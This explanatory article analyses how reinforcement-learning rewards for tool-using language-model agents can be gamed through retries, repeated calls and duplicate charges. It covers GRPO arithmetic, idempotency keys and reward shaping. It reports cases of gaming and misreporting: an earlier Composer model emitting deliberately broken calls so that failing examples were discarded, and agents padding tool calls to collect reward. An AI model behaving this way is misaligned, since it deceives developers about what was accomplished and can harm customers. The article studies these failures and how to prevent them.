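# Reward hacking through retries and repeated tool calls in reinforcement learning

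## How tool-using agents are trained, and what a retry is

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as searching the web, running a shell command, or charging a credit card. Developers train these agents partly by reinforcement learning, which *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) describes as trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and an update makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made in the better-scoring attempts.

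Tools sometimes fail, though. A request can time out, a server can return an error, or a network can deliver the same message twice. The designers of the training environment must decide what happens next and how it affects the score. If they decide carelessly, an agent can score higher by repeating calls, making them fail, or resubmitting work than by doing the task, and training will reinforce that behavior.

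### One attempt at a billing task

The example used throughout is a small task in which an agent must charge a customer 40 dollars exactly once, then email a receipt. The agent has four tools. `create_charge` takes money from the customer's card, `list_charges` returns the charges on the account, `send_email` sends a message, and `finish` ends the attempt with a short report. The task is simplified from one in LIMBO, a set of six simulated online services that Li (2026) used in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* to test how agents recover from failed calls.

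An episode is one complete attempt at a task. It starts with the instruction and a description of the tools. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, which is structured text containing, for example, the name `create_charge`, a customer and an amount. A surrounding program, called the harness, extracts the call, checks its arguments, runs it and adds the result to the transcript. If the arguments are bad, the model gets an error instead and usually tries again, as Armin Ronacher explains in his 2026 essay *Better Models*. Otherwise, the model uses the result to write its next call. A billing episode that goes smoothly has three calls, one to charge the customer, one to send an email and one to finish. Episodes also need a limit. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), Dariani, Wu and colleagues trained agents to answer chemistry questions with tools and stopped episodes after 16 turns.

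Then a checker, usually another program, scores the episode. Cheng, Mishra and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-service agent for a simulated retailer this way in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks*. Their checker gave a single score for the whole episode, which is called an outcome reward. A process reward would score individual steps or calls. The average score on held-out tasks rose from about 0.25 to about 0.44 during the reported run, so the agent still failed more often than it succeeded, even late in training.

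For the billing task, a designer might write a checker that tests whether a 40-dollar charge exists on the account and whether a receipt went out. An agent that charged the customer twice and sent a receipt would also pass.

### How the score changes the policy

The policy is the model viewed as a rule for choosing the next action. It assigns a probability to every possible continuation of the transcript so far, and training changes those probabilities. The common method for training agents is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) calls GRPO the predominant algorithm in recent research on agents.

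GRPO runs the same task several times and compares each episode with the others in its group. Suppose a group has $G$ episodes, episode $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, and the average reward in the group is $m$. The standard deviation $\sigma$ and the advantage $A_i$ of episode $i$ are then

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{(r_1-m)^2 + \cdots + (r_G-m)^2}{G}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{\sigma}$$

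An episode's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the text that the model wrote in that episode more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The update excludes tool results because the server wrote them, not the model.

In each of four example episodes of the billing task, the first `create_charge` call times out. The service made the charge, but its reply never arrived.

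| Episode: what the agent does after the timeout | Charges made | Reward, loose checker | Advantage | Reward, exact checker | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: calls `list_charges`, finds the charge, sends the receipt | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| B: assumes the charge worked, sends the receipt | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| C: calls `create_charge` again, sends the receipt | 2 | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −1 |
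| D: gives up and sends nothing | 1 | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1 |

The loose checker accepts any number of charges, which gives a mean reward of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Under it, training reinforces the double charge as much as the careful look-up and discourages only stopping. The exact checker accepts only a single charge, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and episode C, the double charge, drops from +0.58 to −1. Episode B does well under either checker, although its agent only guessed. Training can discourage that guess only through other episodes in which the charge really did fail.

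The advantage applies to the whole episode, so every call in episode C receives it, including the second charge. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of outcome rewards, since training credits any redundant calls in a successful episode along with the useful ones.

When all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. For pass-or-fail rewards, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that $\sigma$ also sets the strength of the update, which peaks when half the episodes pass. For a policy with success rate $p$, they give the chance that all $G$ episodes in a group get the same reward as $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At a 90 per cent success rate and four episodes, this is about two groups in three. So if a policy has learned to pass by charging twice, and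 nearly always passes, most groups no longer contribute to changing it.

Dividing by $\sigma$ can give a small bonus as much weight as a failure, which is easy to overlook when designing a reward. Suppose all four episodes succeed, but one receives 1.1 instead of 1 because a rule adds a small bonus for an extra call. That episode's advantage is +1.73, the same magnitude as the failed episode's in the table, and the other three get −0.58. Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division, gives the bonus episode an advantage of 0.075, against −0.75 for the failed episode in the table. A third variant, DAPO, keeps the division and discards the unanimous groups.

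### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task as the designer intended. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for reducing visible clutter and does so by hiding things in the wrong cupboards. Episode C, when scored by the loose checker, is an example from billing.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true reward, which captures what the developers want, from the proxy reward, which the training program computes. Hacking occurs when training shifts probability toward outputs that maximize the proxy while degrading the true reward. The paper also cites a stricter formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, under which optimizing the proxy must lower expected performance on the true reward. The looser definition is more practical for an audit, since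 nobody has written down the true reward.

Neither version requires intent. An agent that charges twice after a timeout has made a mistake. The mistake becomes reward hacking when it earns a higher score and training makes it more frequent. A test of a finished model can show that it double-charges, but showing that training caused this requires comparing training runs or stages. A calculation like the one in the table shows only the direction of the incentive, which a real training run may not follow.

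### Who repeats the call

A retry is a call issued again after a failure or an unclear result. The agent can issue the retry itself, for example by writing a second `create_charge` call. That retry appears in the transcript, so the training update acts on it directly. Many such retries are good. Dariani and colleagues show an episode in which the agent wrote an argument name with a space where the tool expected an underscore, got an error, and reissued the call with the correct name. The reference solutions in their data contain only successful calls, so the agent cannot have copied this recovery from them.

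The harness can also retry a call without involving the model. Li tested a wrapper that does this, modelled on common defaults in client software. It resends a call up to three times after a timeout, a server error or a rate-limit refusal, with longer pauses between successive attempts. The model gets only the final result, so its transcript shows one `create_charge` call even if the account shows two charges.

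The lowest level at which a request can be repeated is the network. Some message systems guarantee that a request arrives at least once, which means it sometimes arrives twice. Li calls this redelivery. It produces no error. The agent gets an ordinary success message, and the second charge appears only in the billing service's own records.

Repeats by the harness or the network cause problems in training because the model wrote no text for them. If the checker counts charges, an episode in which the agent called `create_charge` once and did nothing wrong gets a negative advantage. If the checker ignores duplicate charges, they go unnoticed. Someone who audits only the transcripts will also miss them.

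### What a timeout leaves open

A timeout means only that the caller stopped waiting. In the billing task, it is equally consistent with three possibilities. The request may never have reached the service. The service may have made the charge but the reply was lost, as in the table. Or the request may still be in progress and go through a minute later, which is called a late commit.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, point out that the same retry completes the task in the first of these cases and creates a duplicate in the other two. Doing nothing is also risky. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, notes that a caller who assumes success may hide the fact that the action never happened. Liu and colleagues weight the three cases equally in their simulator, so a bare retry there duplicates the action two times in three, and giving up leaves it undone one time in three. The mix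 on a real service will differ, and the caller usually can't know it.

Fully trained models also cannot tell whether a timed-out request took effect. Li ran agents in pairs of simulated worlds that differed only in whether it had. The agent's first action after the timeout was the same in both worlds in 87 per cent of pairs, which is no lower than the 82 per cent agreement between two runs of the same world.

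After the timeout, the agent can call `list_charges` to check whether the charge went through. This check, called a read-back, distinguishes a completed charge from one that never started, provided the list is up to date. An empty list doesn't rule out a late commit, because the charge appears only once it has gone through. If the service accepts an idempotency key, a label that lets it recognize a repeated request and execute it only once, the agent can retry without risking a duplicate charge. An explicit refusal is much easier to handle than a timeout. An "Unknown argument" error, for example, means that nothing ran, so a corrected retry is safe. In Li's tests, clear-cut failures like this led to duplicates in only 0.4 per cent of episodes.

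### What a repeat can do to the score

An auditor who finds repeated calls in a training run needs to know how each repeat bears on the score, because the repairs differ.

- A repeat may earn reward. Dariani and colleagues tried a reward for covering the calls in a reference solution, with nothing deducted for extras, and the trained agent made about 18 calls per question where the reference solutions averaged about 3.
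- It may cost nothing. Cursor, the company behind a coding editor of the same name, observes in its 2026 account of training the coding model Composer 2.5 that one failed call among hundreds barely moves the final reward.
- It may escape a penalty, as when an earlier Composer learned to emit deliberately broken calls on tasks it would probably fail, because the training pipeline threw those examples away, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.
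- It may buy another chance with the checker, if the agent can resubmit until some answer passes.
- It may do harm that the score leaves out, like the second 40-dollar charge under the loose checker.

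## Specifying what a failed or repeated call does

Each tool in a training environment needs a contract, written before the reward is designed. The contract specifies whether repeating a call changes anything, whether the tool accepts an idempotency key, where the agent can read the effect back and how soon it shows up there, how long a timed-out request can keep running, and whether anyone can undo the effect. These properties determine which mistakes an agent can avoid, and training can help only with those.

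### Writing the contract

LIMBO's six simulated services follow the conventions of real ones, and their answers differ a lot, as these six operations show.

| Operation | Safe to repeat? | Accepts a key? | Where the effect shows | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge a customer | No | Yes | Charge list, at once | Full refund |
| Refund a charge | Yes, a second refund only returns an error | Not needed | Charge list, at once | None |
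| Send an email | No | No | Sent folder, within 2 minutes | None |
| Post on X | No | No | Nowhere | Delete the post by its ID |
| Insert a batch of rows | No, and a failure can leave part of the batch behind | No | Table query, at once | Delete rows by ID |
| Start a deployment | No | No | Run list, at once | Cancel the run before it finishes |

The agent may not be able to undo a call that the undo column lists as reversible. For example, it needs a post's ID to delete the post, and after a timeout that ID is lost with the reply. Even if the agent refunds a double charge, Li counts it as a duplicate because the second charge still happened.

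The table has no column for how long a request can keep running after it times out, because none of the LIMBO tools specifies a limit. Li notes that few real interfaces do. This running time is separate from the Sent folder's two-minute lag, which starts only when the email goes out. An email may still be unsent when its request times out, so it can take more than two minutes after the timeout to appear in the folder.

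Even a call that just sets a value can be unsafe to repeat if another client changes the value in between. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) constructs an example in a replicated data store called Bodega. One client sets a value to 1, and the reply is slow. A second client reads the 1 and changes it to 2. The first client then times out and resends its request, which puts the value back to 1 and erases the second client's work. A conditional write avoids this by applying the change only if the record still has the value the caller expects. LIMBO's tool for updating a ticket's status has this option.

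Many builders connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the de facto standard, which can express part of a contract. An MCP tool can carry four yes-or-no hints, one of which, `idempotentHint`, marks it as safe to retry after a failure. None of the hints covers idempotency keys, delays before a call's effects become visible, or how long a call can stay in flight. The maintainers explain on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that a tool without hints counts as non-idempotent, that many servers ship without them, and that nothing enforces them. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), warns that MCP leaves idempotency to implementers, who may overlook it.

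Statements about lag and consistency have to go into the tool's description, where they make a difference. When Li removed all of them from the descriptions, duplicates rose from 22 to 34 per cent. Adding a warning to each write that it was not idempotent didn't help, with duplicates at 24 per cent.

The contract should also cover error messages. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lists both invalid input and API failures under MCP's single error flag for failures during a tool's execution. Only invalid input guarantees that nothing ran, so an environment's error text should identify which one occurred. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for networks of agents, bases its retry rules on this distinction. After a timeout, a client may repeat a read-only query, but it must look up the status of the original request before repeating a submission. It should not automatically retry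 a call that returned an explicit parameter or authorization error.

### What the LIMBO tests found

Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine recent models from five providers, in a bare function-calling loop and in three production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI). This study and the other agent studies in this section involved no training, so their results show how current models behave with a given contract, not what an agent would learn from it.

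The tasks are routine office work, such as billing several customers or announcing a release, and each faulted episode has a fault attached to one particular write. There are twelve faults:

- Four are timeouts. The request never executes, or executes but the reply goes missing, or executes 90 seconds late, or executes between 40 seconds and two hours late.
- Two are server errors with the code 500, one where nothing ran and a misleading one where the change went through.
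- One is a batch that stops halfway, and one is a redelivered request.
- The other four are unambiguous: a rate limit, a temporary refusal, a lasting outage and a renamed field.

For grading, Li keeps an effect ledger, a record, hidden from the agent, of every change the services executed. Grading starts only after any requests still in flight when the agent calls `finish` have completed. This detail is worth copying in other training environments, because a checker that runs at the moment of `finish` can find one charge on an account that is about to have two, and reward the episode.

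When the write succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the write in 0.5 per cent of episodes. They nearly always read back before acting. They duplicated it more often, in 8 per cent of episodes, when they received the misleading 500 error. Two weaker models, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, duplicated in 18 and 47 per cent of those two kinds of episode. The stronger models' low rates don't come from reluctance to retry, since agents finished the task 99 per cent of the time when the request had demonstrably never run.

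On late commits, though, the same six models duplicated the action in 56 per cent of episodes. GPT-6 Astra did best, at 25 per cent. In one episode that Li reproduces, it called in the simulated human operator instead of resending a LinkedIn post, and the original post arrived 90 seconds after it was sent. On redelivery, which produces no error, the six models duplicated the action in 74 per cent of episodes, with little difference between them.

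In Li's statistical analysis of what predicts a duplicate, the choice of model accounted for 53 per cent of the explained variation on faults that an immediate read-back can resolve. On late commits and redelivery, the choice of model accounted for 8 per cent and the tool's contract for 81 per cent.

A read-back whose delay the contract doesn't mention can do more harm than having none, despite the usual advice to give every write one. Among the strongest models, writes with no read-back had fewer duplicates (13 per cent) than writes with one (about 30 per cent). Agents that had no way to check asked the operator in 87 per cent of episodes, while those with a read-back checked before the write had appeared and trusted the empty list. The simulated operator always knew the truth, so a real one would probably help less.

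All of these rates come from instructions whose last sentence asked for every action to happen exactly once. In a paired test on six models, removing that sentence raised the duplicate rate from 12 to 22 per cent for faults that a read-back resolves, and from 58 to 71 per cent for late commits. Training prompts that include such a sentence may therefore make an agent look more careful than it will be for users who leave it out.

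### Why checking first is not enough

Li proves that better models cannot make checking work for late commits. When a call to a `create_charge` tool that doesn't accept keys times out, the request may have been lost, or it may still be on its way and execute after a delay $\delta$. The agent gets the same timeout and reads an empty charge list in both cases, so it can't tell which happened.

Now suppose the agent is dependable, meaning that in the world where the request vanished it always gets the customer charged within some time $T$. To do that, it must resend the charge before $T$ runs out. Its observations up to that point are the same in the other world, so it resends there too. Then the original request executes, and the customer pays 80 dollars. Li states the result for every delay $\delta > T + \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the visibility lag of the charge list.

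The proof applies to any policy that acts only on what it observes, including every policy that training could produce. Training can change how often the agent resends, but it cannot teach the agent to resend only in the world where resending is correct.

With the exact checker from the billing example, what an agent learns to do after a timeout and an empty read-back depends on $q$, the share of these cases in which the original request is still in flight. Resending passes with probability $1-q$, and sending the receipt without resending passes with probability $q$. If a builder sets $q$ to 0.2, resending scores better, and an agent that learns to resend will double-charge in every late-commit case. If $q$ is 0.8, assuming that the charge will arrive scores better. If the environment has no late commits, checking once and resending is always correct, so training never penalizes it. The agent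 adapts to the fault mix the builder chose, which may not resemble the real service's. With the loose checker, resending always passes, regardless of $q$.

This calculation changes if the agent can ask someone, such as LIMBO's operator, because asking can be right in both worlds. It also changes if the agent knows the limit on how long a call can stay in flight.

### The price of waiting

If the contract guarantees that no request executes more than $\Delta$ seconds after the caller sent it, the agent can wait $\Delta + \lambda$ seconds and then get a reliable read-back. Li tested this approach with a wrapper that holds back a repeated write, waits for an assumed limit to pass, and then checks. The table shows the share of late-commit episodes in which every required action happened exactly once.

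| Harness policy | Original executes after 90 s | Original executes after 40 s to 2 h | Mean simulated time per episode, variable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wrapper | 39% | 34% | 2.8 min |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 min |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | not run | not run |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Wait 15 minutes | not run | 71% | 14.3 min |
| Wait 1 hour | not run | 84% | 49.9 min |
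| Keys on every write, attached by the harness | 93% | 94% | 1.5 min |

Waiting works very well when the delay is short and known, even better than keys. When the delay varies, the wait needed quickly becomes long. Li drew the variable delays log-uniformly between 40 seconds and two hours, so a wait of $\Delta$ seconds covers a share $\ln(\Delta/40)/\ln(180)$ of them. Covering 99 per cent would take 114 minutes.

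When a call committed late, all 123 agents that waited at least a minute on their own initiative before resending produced a duplicate. Nearly all of them had waited out the documented visibility lag, but they counted it from the error instead of from when the call executed. If an email is sent 90 seconds late and can take another two minutes to appear in the Sent folder, the folder may stay empty for three and a half minutes. An agent that checks after two minutes finds nothing and sends a second copy.

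LIMBO runs on a virtual clock, so an hour of simulated waiting takes no real time. If the reward doesn't penalize simulated time, an agent trained in it could learn to wait far longer than any user would put up with.

### Reusing a key

With a key, the agent does not need to know which world it is in. Suppose the billing service executes each key at most once and answers a repeat with the original result. The agent sends the charge with a key and, after a timeout, resends it with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement. Every copy carries that key, including one still in flight and any copy the network delivers twice, so at most one of them can charge the customer. Once the agent gets an acknowledgement, it knows the customer was charged exactly once. This is Li's second proof, which for batches also requires that an interrupted batch resume where it stopped.

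In LIMBO's original contract, only two of the eleven non-idempotent write paths accept a key. Li changed the contract so that all eleven did, and documented the new parameter in the tool descriptions. Across four models, duplicates fell from 28 to 4 per cent. They fell from 61 to 9 per cent on late commits and from 74 to 7 per cent on redelivery. The agents attached a key in 98 per cent of faulted episodes without being instructed to. When the harness also attached keys, exactly-once success across all faults reached 99 per cent.

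*UndoBench* (2026), a separate benchmark of how agents recover from failures, reports a similar result. With idempotent writes across the whole benchmark, there were no duplicates in 960 trials, and the recovery score rose from 33 to 97 per cent. The 21 remaining failures came from model-provider errors before the first tool call or from malformed arguments later.

Real services attach conditions to their keys, and a simulated service should probably include them. LIMBO's billing keys imitate those of the payment company Stripe. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* gives the rules for version 1 of its interface. Stripe saves the first response to each key once execution has begun, and replays it for every repeat. It rejects a repeat that has different parameters. Stripe may delete a key after at least 24 hours, and then treats any repeat as a new request. *RetryBench* also notes that Stripe's guarantee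 depends on how long it keeps keys and on matching parameters.

The saved responses include 500 errors, so an agent can't simply resend a request until it gets an acknowledgement. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to treat the outcome of a 500 as unknown. Resending with the same key returns the same 500 every time, and resending with a new key risks a second charge, so the agent has to look up the charge and reconcile the records. A 409 can mean that a request with the same key is still executing, in which case the agent should wait and retry with that key. An agent trained only on services where a keyed retry always eventually succeeds would have no practice handling either response.

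### How keys fail

Some duplicates remained even with keys on every write, and Li traced them. None of the 432 late-commit retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate. In another 56, the agent sent the first call without a key and added one only when it retried. The service could not connect the two requests, and 68 per cent of these retries produced a duplicate. In the last two cases, the agent changed the key, for instance by appending "-retry1", and both produced duplicates.

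The same mistake occurs in ordinary software. *The End of Consensus Research?* reports that Bodega's client gives every retry of a timed-out write a new request identifier, so the server treats the original and the retry as separate writes and can execute both.

A key formula can build this error in. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe a wrapper that checks whether an action took effect before retrying it, and that computes the key as

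$$k = \text{hash}(\text{agent ID},\ \text{action type},\ \text{payload},\ \text{time bucket})$$

A hash turns its inputs into a short code, and the same inputs always give the same code. A time bucket is the number of the time interval that contains the call. If intervals are $w$ seconds long, a call at time $t$ falls in bucket $\lfloor t/w \rfloor$, which is $t/w$ rounded down.

The paper doesn't give a value for $w$, so take 60 seconds as an example. The agent charges the customer at second 50, which is bucket 0. The call times out after 30 seconds, and the retry at second 80 falls in bucket 1. One input to the hash has changed, so the key has too, and the service executes both charges. If the first call can fall anywhere in its bucket with equal probability, a retry $d$ seconds later gets a new key with probability

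$$P(\text{new key}) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{d}{w}\right)$$

A retry sent 30 seconds after the original call falls in a new time bucket, and so gets a new key, one time in two with one-minute buckets, one in ten with five-minute buckets, and about one in 2,900 with day-long buckets. But day-long buckets can block legitimate charges. If a customer owes two separate charges of 40 dollars on the same day, only one goes through, because both have the same payload and therefore the same key.

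In fairness to Mansoor and colleagues, their published algorithm takes the key as an input and passes the same one to each attempt. The bucket matters only if something computes the key again, such as a restarted process or a model that writes the call a second time. The second case could easily arise. Their experiments allowed one retry per operation, and with that setting the algorithm as printed sends the retry and then returns "failure" without reading its result. A model that gets that message may well call the tool again. (The code they ran may differ from the printed version.)

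Including the payload in the hash is risky for language models in particular. A model that rewrites an email will often change a few words, which produces a new key, so the system sends the second copy. Stripe's rule is safer here because reusing a key with different parameters returns an error.

Their results don't show how much the keys contributed. On a task that ends with a welcome message, duplicates fell from 72 to 20 per cent of runs at the highest fault level. But the comparison agent was told to retry without checking and to omit keys, so the baseline is weak. In a separate run, a version that checked and never retried had fewer duplicates than the full wrapper (20 per cent compared with 28 per cent).

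The remedy is to tie each key to the action the user wants done. Stripe suggests using a random identifier or one derived from an object such as a shopping cart, and advises storing the key if retries must still work after a restart. For the billing task, the invoice number would work. Li recommends that the harness set one key per intended action and overwrite any key the model supplies on a retry. That would have prevented the duplicates caused by changed keys. Nobody has tested whether an agent trained with such a harness stops attaching keys itself, which would matter if the agent later runs without the harness.

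### Retries below the model

In LIMBO, careless defaults did the most damage when the harness retried calls automatically. Li's wrapper with common client settings cut exactly-once success from 72 to 50 per cent. When a charge had gone through but the reply was lost, the wrapper charged the customer again before the model could check. A more cautious wrapper, which retried only after rate limits and temporary refusals, barely changed the success rate.

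On most other measures the harmful wrapper looked like an improvement. Task success, which ignores duplicates, stayed at 100 per cent. Episodes needed 6.6 tool calls instead of 8.7, and they used about 30 per cent fewer tokens and less than half the simulated time. A team choosing its training harness by pass rate, token use and simulated time would therefore pick this one.

Automatic retries are safe when they carry the same key, which Stripe's client libraries can generate and reuse for each retry. MCP makes this harder because it has no standard field for a key. The request ID can't serve as one because a reissued call must have a new ID. Clients have to reissue a call when its response stream breaks, because the July revision, described in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), removed the means of resuming the stream. The server must treat the closed stream as a cancellation,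 but according to Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, it only "should" stop working on the request as soon as practical. A charge can therefore go through after the connection drops, and the reissued call can add a second charge. Until the standard changes, the builder has to add a key as an ordinary argument of the tool and make the server honor it.

Smarter wrappers also have limits. Li gave one complete information about every request in flight, but under the original contract it reached only 87 per cent exactly-once success. Nearly all the remaining duplicates were redelivered writes without key support, which caller-side software cannot prevent.

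A realistic wrapper even made one strong model, GPT-6 Sol, duplicate more writes. The wrapper included a message that it would verify before any identical retry. GPT-6 Sol relied on this check. It asked the operator in 3 per cent of late-commit episodes, down from 12, and duplicated 71 per cent of the writes, up from 50. The check could not detect requests in flight any better than the model could. Li suggests attaching keys silently, or telling the model that the outcome is unknown without promising to find out.

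## Choosing whether the reward counts calls or results

The tool contract determines what a repeated call does to the customer's account, while the reward determines how that call affects the policy. A builder can give points for the calls an agent makes, the results it achieves, or both. Builders may want to reward calls early in training, when the agent almost never completes the task. If only results earn points, a group in which every episode fails gives the agent nothing to learn from. A small bonus for each call that runs without an error solves this problem, but it also lets the agent earn more points by repeating calls.

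### The arithmetic of a bonus per call

Suppose the billing environment gives a bonus of 0.1 for every successful call and a reward of 1 for finishing the task, and ends each episode after 16 steps. An honest agent charges the customer, checks the charge list, emails the receipt and finishes. It earns three bonuses and the completion reward, 1.3 in total. An agent that calls `list_charges` 16 times and never finishes earns 1.6. The highest-scoring strategy is to do the honest work, add 12 pointless look-ups and finish on the last step, which earns 15 bonuses and the completion reward, 2.5 in total.

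A smaller bonus fixes only part of this. Let $b$ be the bonus, $R$ the completion reward, $H$ the step limit and $k$ the number of calls the task needs. Calling until time runs out beats honest work when

$$bH > R + bk, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad b > \frac{R}{H-k}$$

Here the threshold is 1/13, or about 0.077. With a bonus of 0.05, endless calling earns 0.8 and honest work earns 1.15. Padding still earns more than honest work, because its return of $R + b(H-1)$ exceeds the honest return of $R + bk$ for every positive $b$, as long as the agent has steps to spare.

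Shrinking the bonus also doesn't weaken the pressure to pad when every episode in a group finishes the task, because GRPO's division by $\sigma$ cancels the bonus's size. In groups that include failures, a tiny bonus hardly matters, since the failures account for most of the spread in rewards. But as the agent gets closer to finishing the task every time, those groups become rarer and the pressure to pad grows.

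*MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that some designers reward the fraction of calls that succeed. This removes the reward for sheer volume, since three successes out of three score the same as fifteen out of fifteen. But an agent that has had a failed call can still raise its score by making more calls. If one of its three calls failed, it scores 0.67, and twelve more look-ups that can't fail raise that to 14/15, or 0.93.

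The problem is much older than language-model agents. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20 per cent higher on average than human players, without finishing the race. Dharna and colleagues conclude that a reward for collecting items along a path becomes a trap if the items come back. A reward for each successful tool call has the same flaw, because the agent can immediately repeat the call and collect the reward again.

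### Paying for progress instead

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a designer can add without changing what the best policy is. The designer gives every state $s$ of the task a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher the closer the task is to completion. The extra reward for a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

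$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much less a reward counts for arriving one step later. GRPO as described earlier scores whole episodes without a discount, so $\gamma$ is 1 and the extra reward is just the change in potential. A repeated call that leaves the state as it was earns $\Phi(s) - \Phi(s) = 0$. Over an episode that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_T$, the intermediate terms cancel:

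$$F(s_0,s_1) + F(s_1,s_2) + \cdots + F(s_{T-1},s_T) = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

No detour can raise this total, however many calls it contains. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that if the designer knows nothing further about the environment, any extra reward without this form may make a worse policy optimal. The exception is rescaling the whole reward, which is harmless. DeepMind (2020) explains the boat race in these terms, since the points for hitting targets did not come from a potential.

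For the billing task, the potential could be 0.1 if the account has exactly one 40-dollar charge, plus 0.1 if the agent has sent the receipt. The first charge then earns a reward of 0.1, and a look-up earns nothing. A second charge reduces the reward by 0.1 because the account no longer has exactly one charge. If the agent also had a refund tool, refunding the extra charge would earn the 0.1 back, so a loop of charging and refunding would add nothing to the total reward.

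The deductions are essential. If the designer rewards the agent with 0.1 whenever a correct charge appears and deducts nothing when it disappears, the agent can add and remove the charge repeatedly, gaining 0.1 each time. Dharna and colleagues report the same mistake in an environment based on the game StarCraft II, which rewarded agents for damaging enemy units. Some of those units had shields that regenerate, so the agents held off destroying them, let the shields recover and then hit them again. A potential that falls as the enemy's shields recover would have deducted the points the agents gained by damaging them.

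For a language-model agent, the potential has to depend on the task and ignore the transcript's length, because the transcript is part of the agent's state and grows with every repeat. The effect ledger is a good basis for the potential. A potential based only on the ledger gives no credit for even a useful read-back, because a read-back changes only the information the agent has. To credit read-backs, a builder can add a term for whether the agent has checked since the last unclear result, so that only the first check after that result earns credit.

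The extra reward preserves the ranking of episodes only if every episode ends at the same potential, normally zero. The total extra reward is then $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every episode of the task, and GRPO removes it when subtracting the group mean. Shaping that preserves the ranking therefore has no effect when the algorithm scores whole episodes, and helps only with algorithms that assign credit to individual steps. A builder using ordinary GRPO can instead keep the final potential, which amounts to partial credit for unfinished work.

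| What the agent does | 0.1 per successful call | Potential kept at the end | Potential reset to zero at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, checks, emails, finishes | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Looks up charges 16 times, never finishes | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Does the honest work, pads it to 15 calls, finishes | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Charges once, then stops without finishing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Partial credit doesn't reward repetition, but it can give an agent a reason to stop halfway if continuing the task might undo what it has already achieved.

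### Four rewards for the same chemistry agent

Dariani and colleagues compared four rewards directly by training Qwen-2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, under each one for 100 steps. They skipped the usual warm-up on example solutions so that it wouldn't suppress any bad habits the reward permitted. They tested every version on the same 200 questions. Each question comes with a reference chain of two to six tool calls, with an average of 3.15.

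One reward measured only recall, the share of the reference calls that the agent made with matching arguments. The other three included precision, the share of the agent's calls that the reference also contains. The table compares the untrained model with the recall-only version and the precision-aware version that Dariani and colleagues adopted. Its first two rows compare only tool names, not arguments.

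| | Untrained | Recall only | Recall and precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 86.2% | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Precision | 85.1% | 19.7% | 94.3% |
| Calls per question | not reported | 18.33 | 3.06 |
| Calls to a tool already used | not reported | 49.6% | 1.1% |
| Episodes that never reach an answer | not reported | 97.0% | 0% |

Training on recall alone bought 12 points of recall and cost 65 points of precision, and the agent almost stopped answering questions. With precision in the reward, the problem disappeared. The other two precision-aware rewards gave 3.13 and 3.16 calls per question, with under 4 per cent going to a tool already used, and every episode ended in an answer. Since only the reward differed between these runs, this is good evidence that the reward caused the behavior, at least for one small model on one benchmark. (The average of 18.33 exceeds the paper's stated budget of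 16 calls, a discrepancy it does not explain.)

The precision-aware rewards use the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $C$. For an agent that makes 18 calls, of which 3 are the 3 it needed,

$$C = \frac{3}{3} = 1, \qquad P = \frac{3}{18} \approx 0.17, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PC}{P+C} = \frac{2}{7} \approx 0.29$$

The training program rescales each score to run from −1 to 1. The 18-call episode gets the full reward of 1 under recall, the same as a perfect three-call episode, but gets −0.43 under F1.

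So the recall reward gave no credit for repeating a call, unlike the 0.1 bonus in the billing example, but it didn't penalize repeats either. The agent probably made them because they were an easy way to guess. Suppose it has missed one reference call and each further attempt has a 10 per cent chance of hitting it. Thirteen more attempts find it with probability $1 - 0.9^{13}$, or about 75 per cent, and the misses don't lower the reward. The reward also didn't depend on the final answer, so there was no penalty for running out of budget before answering.

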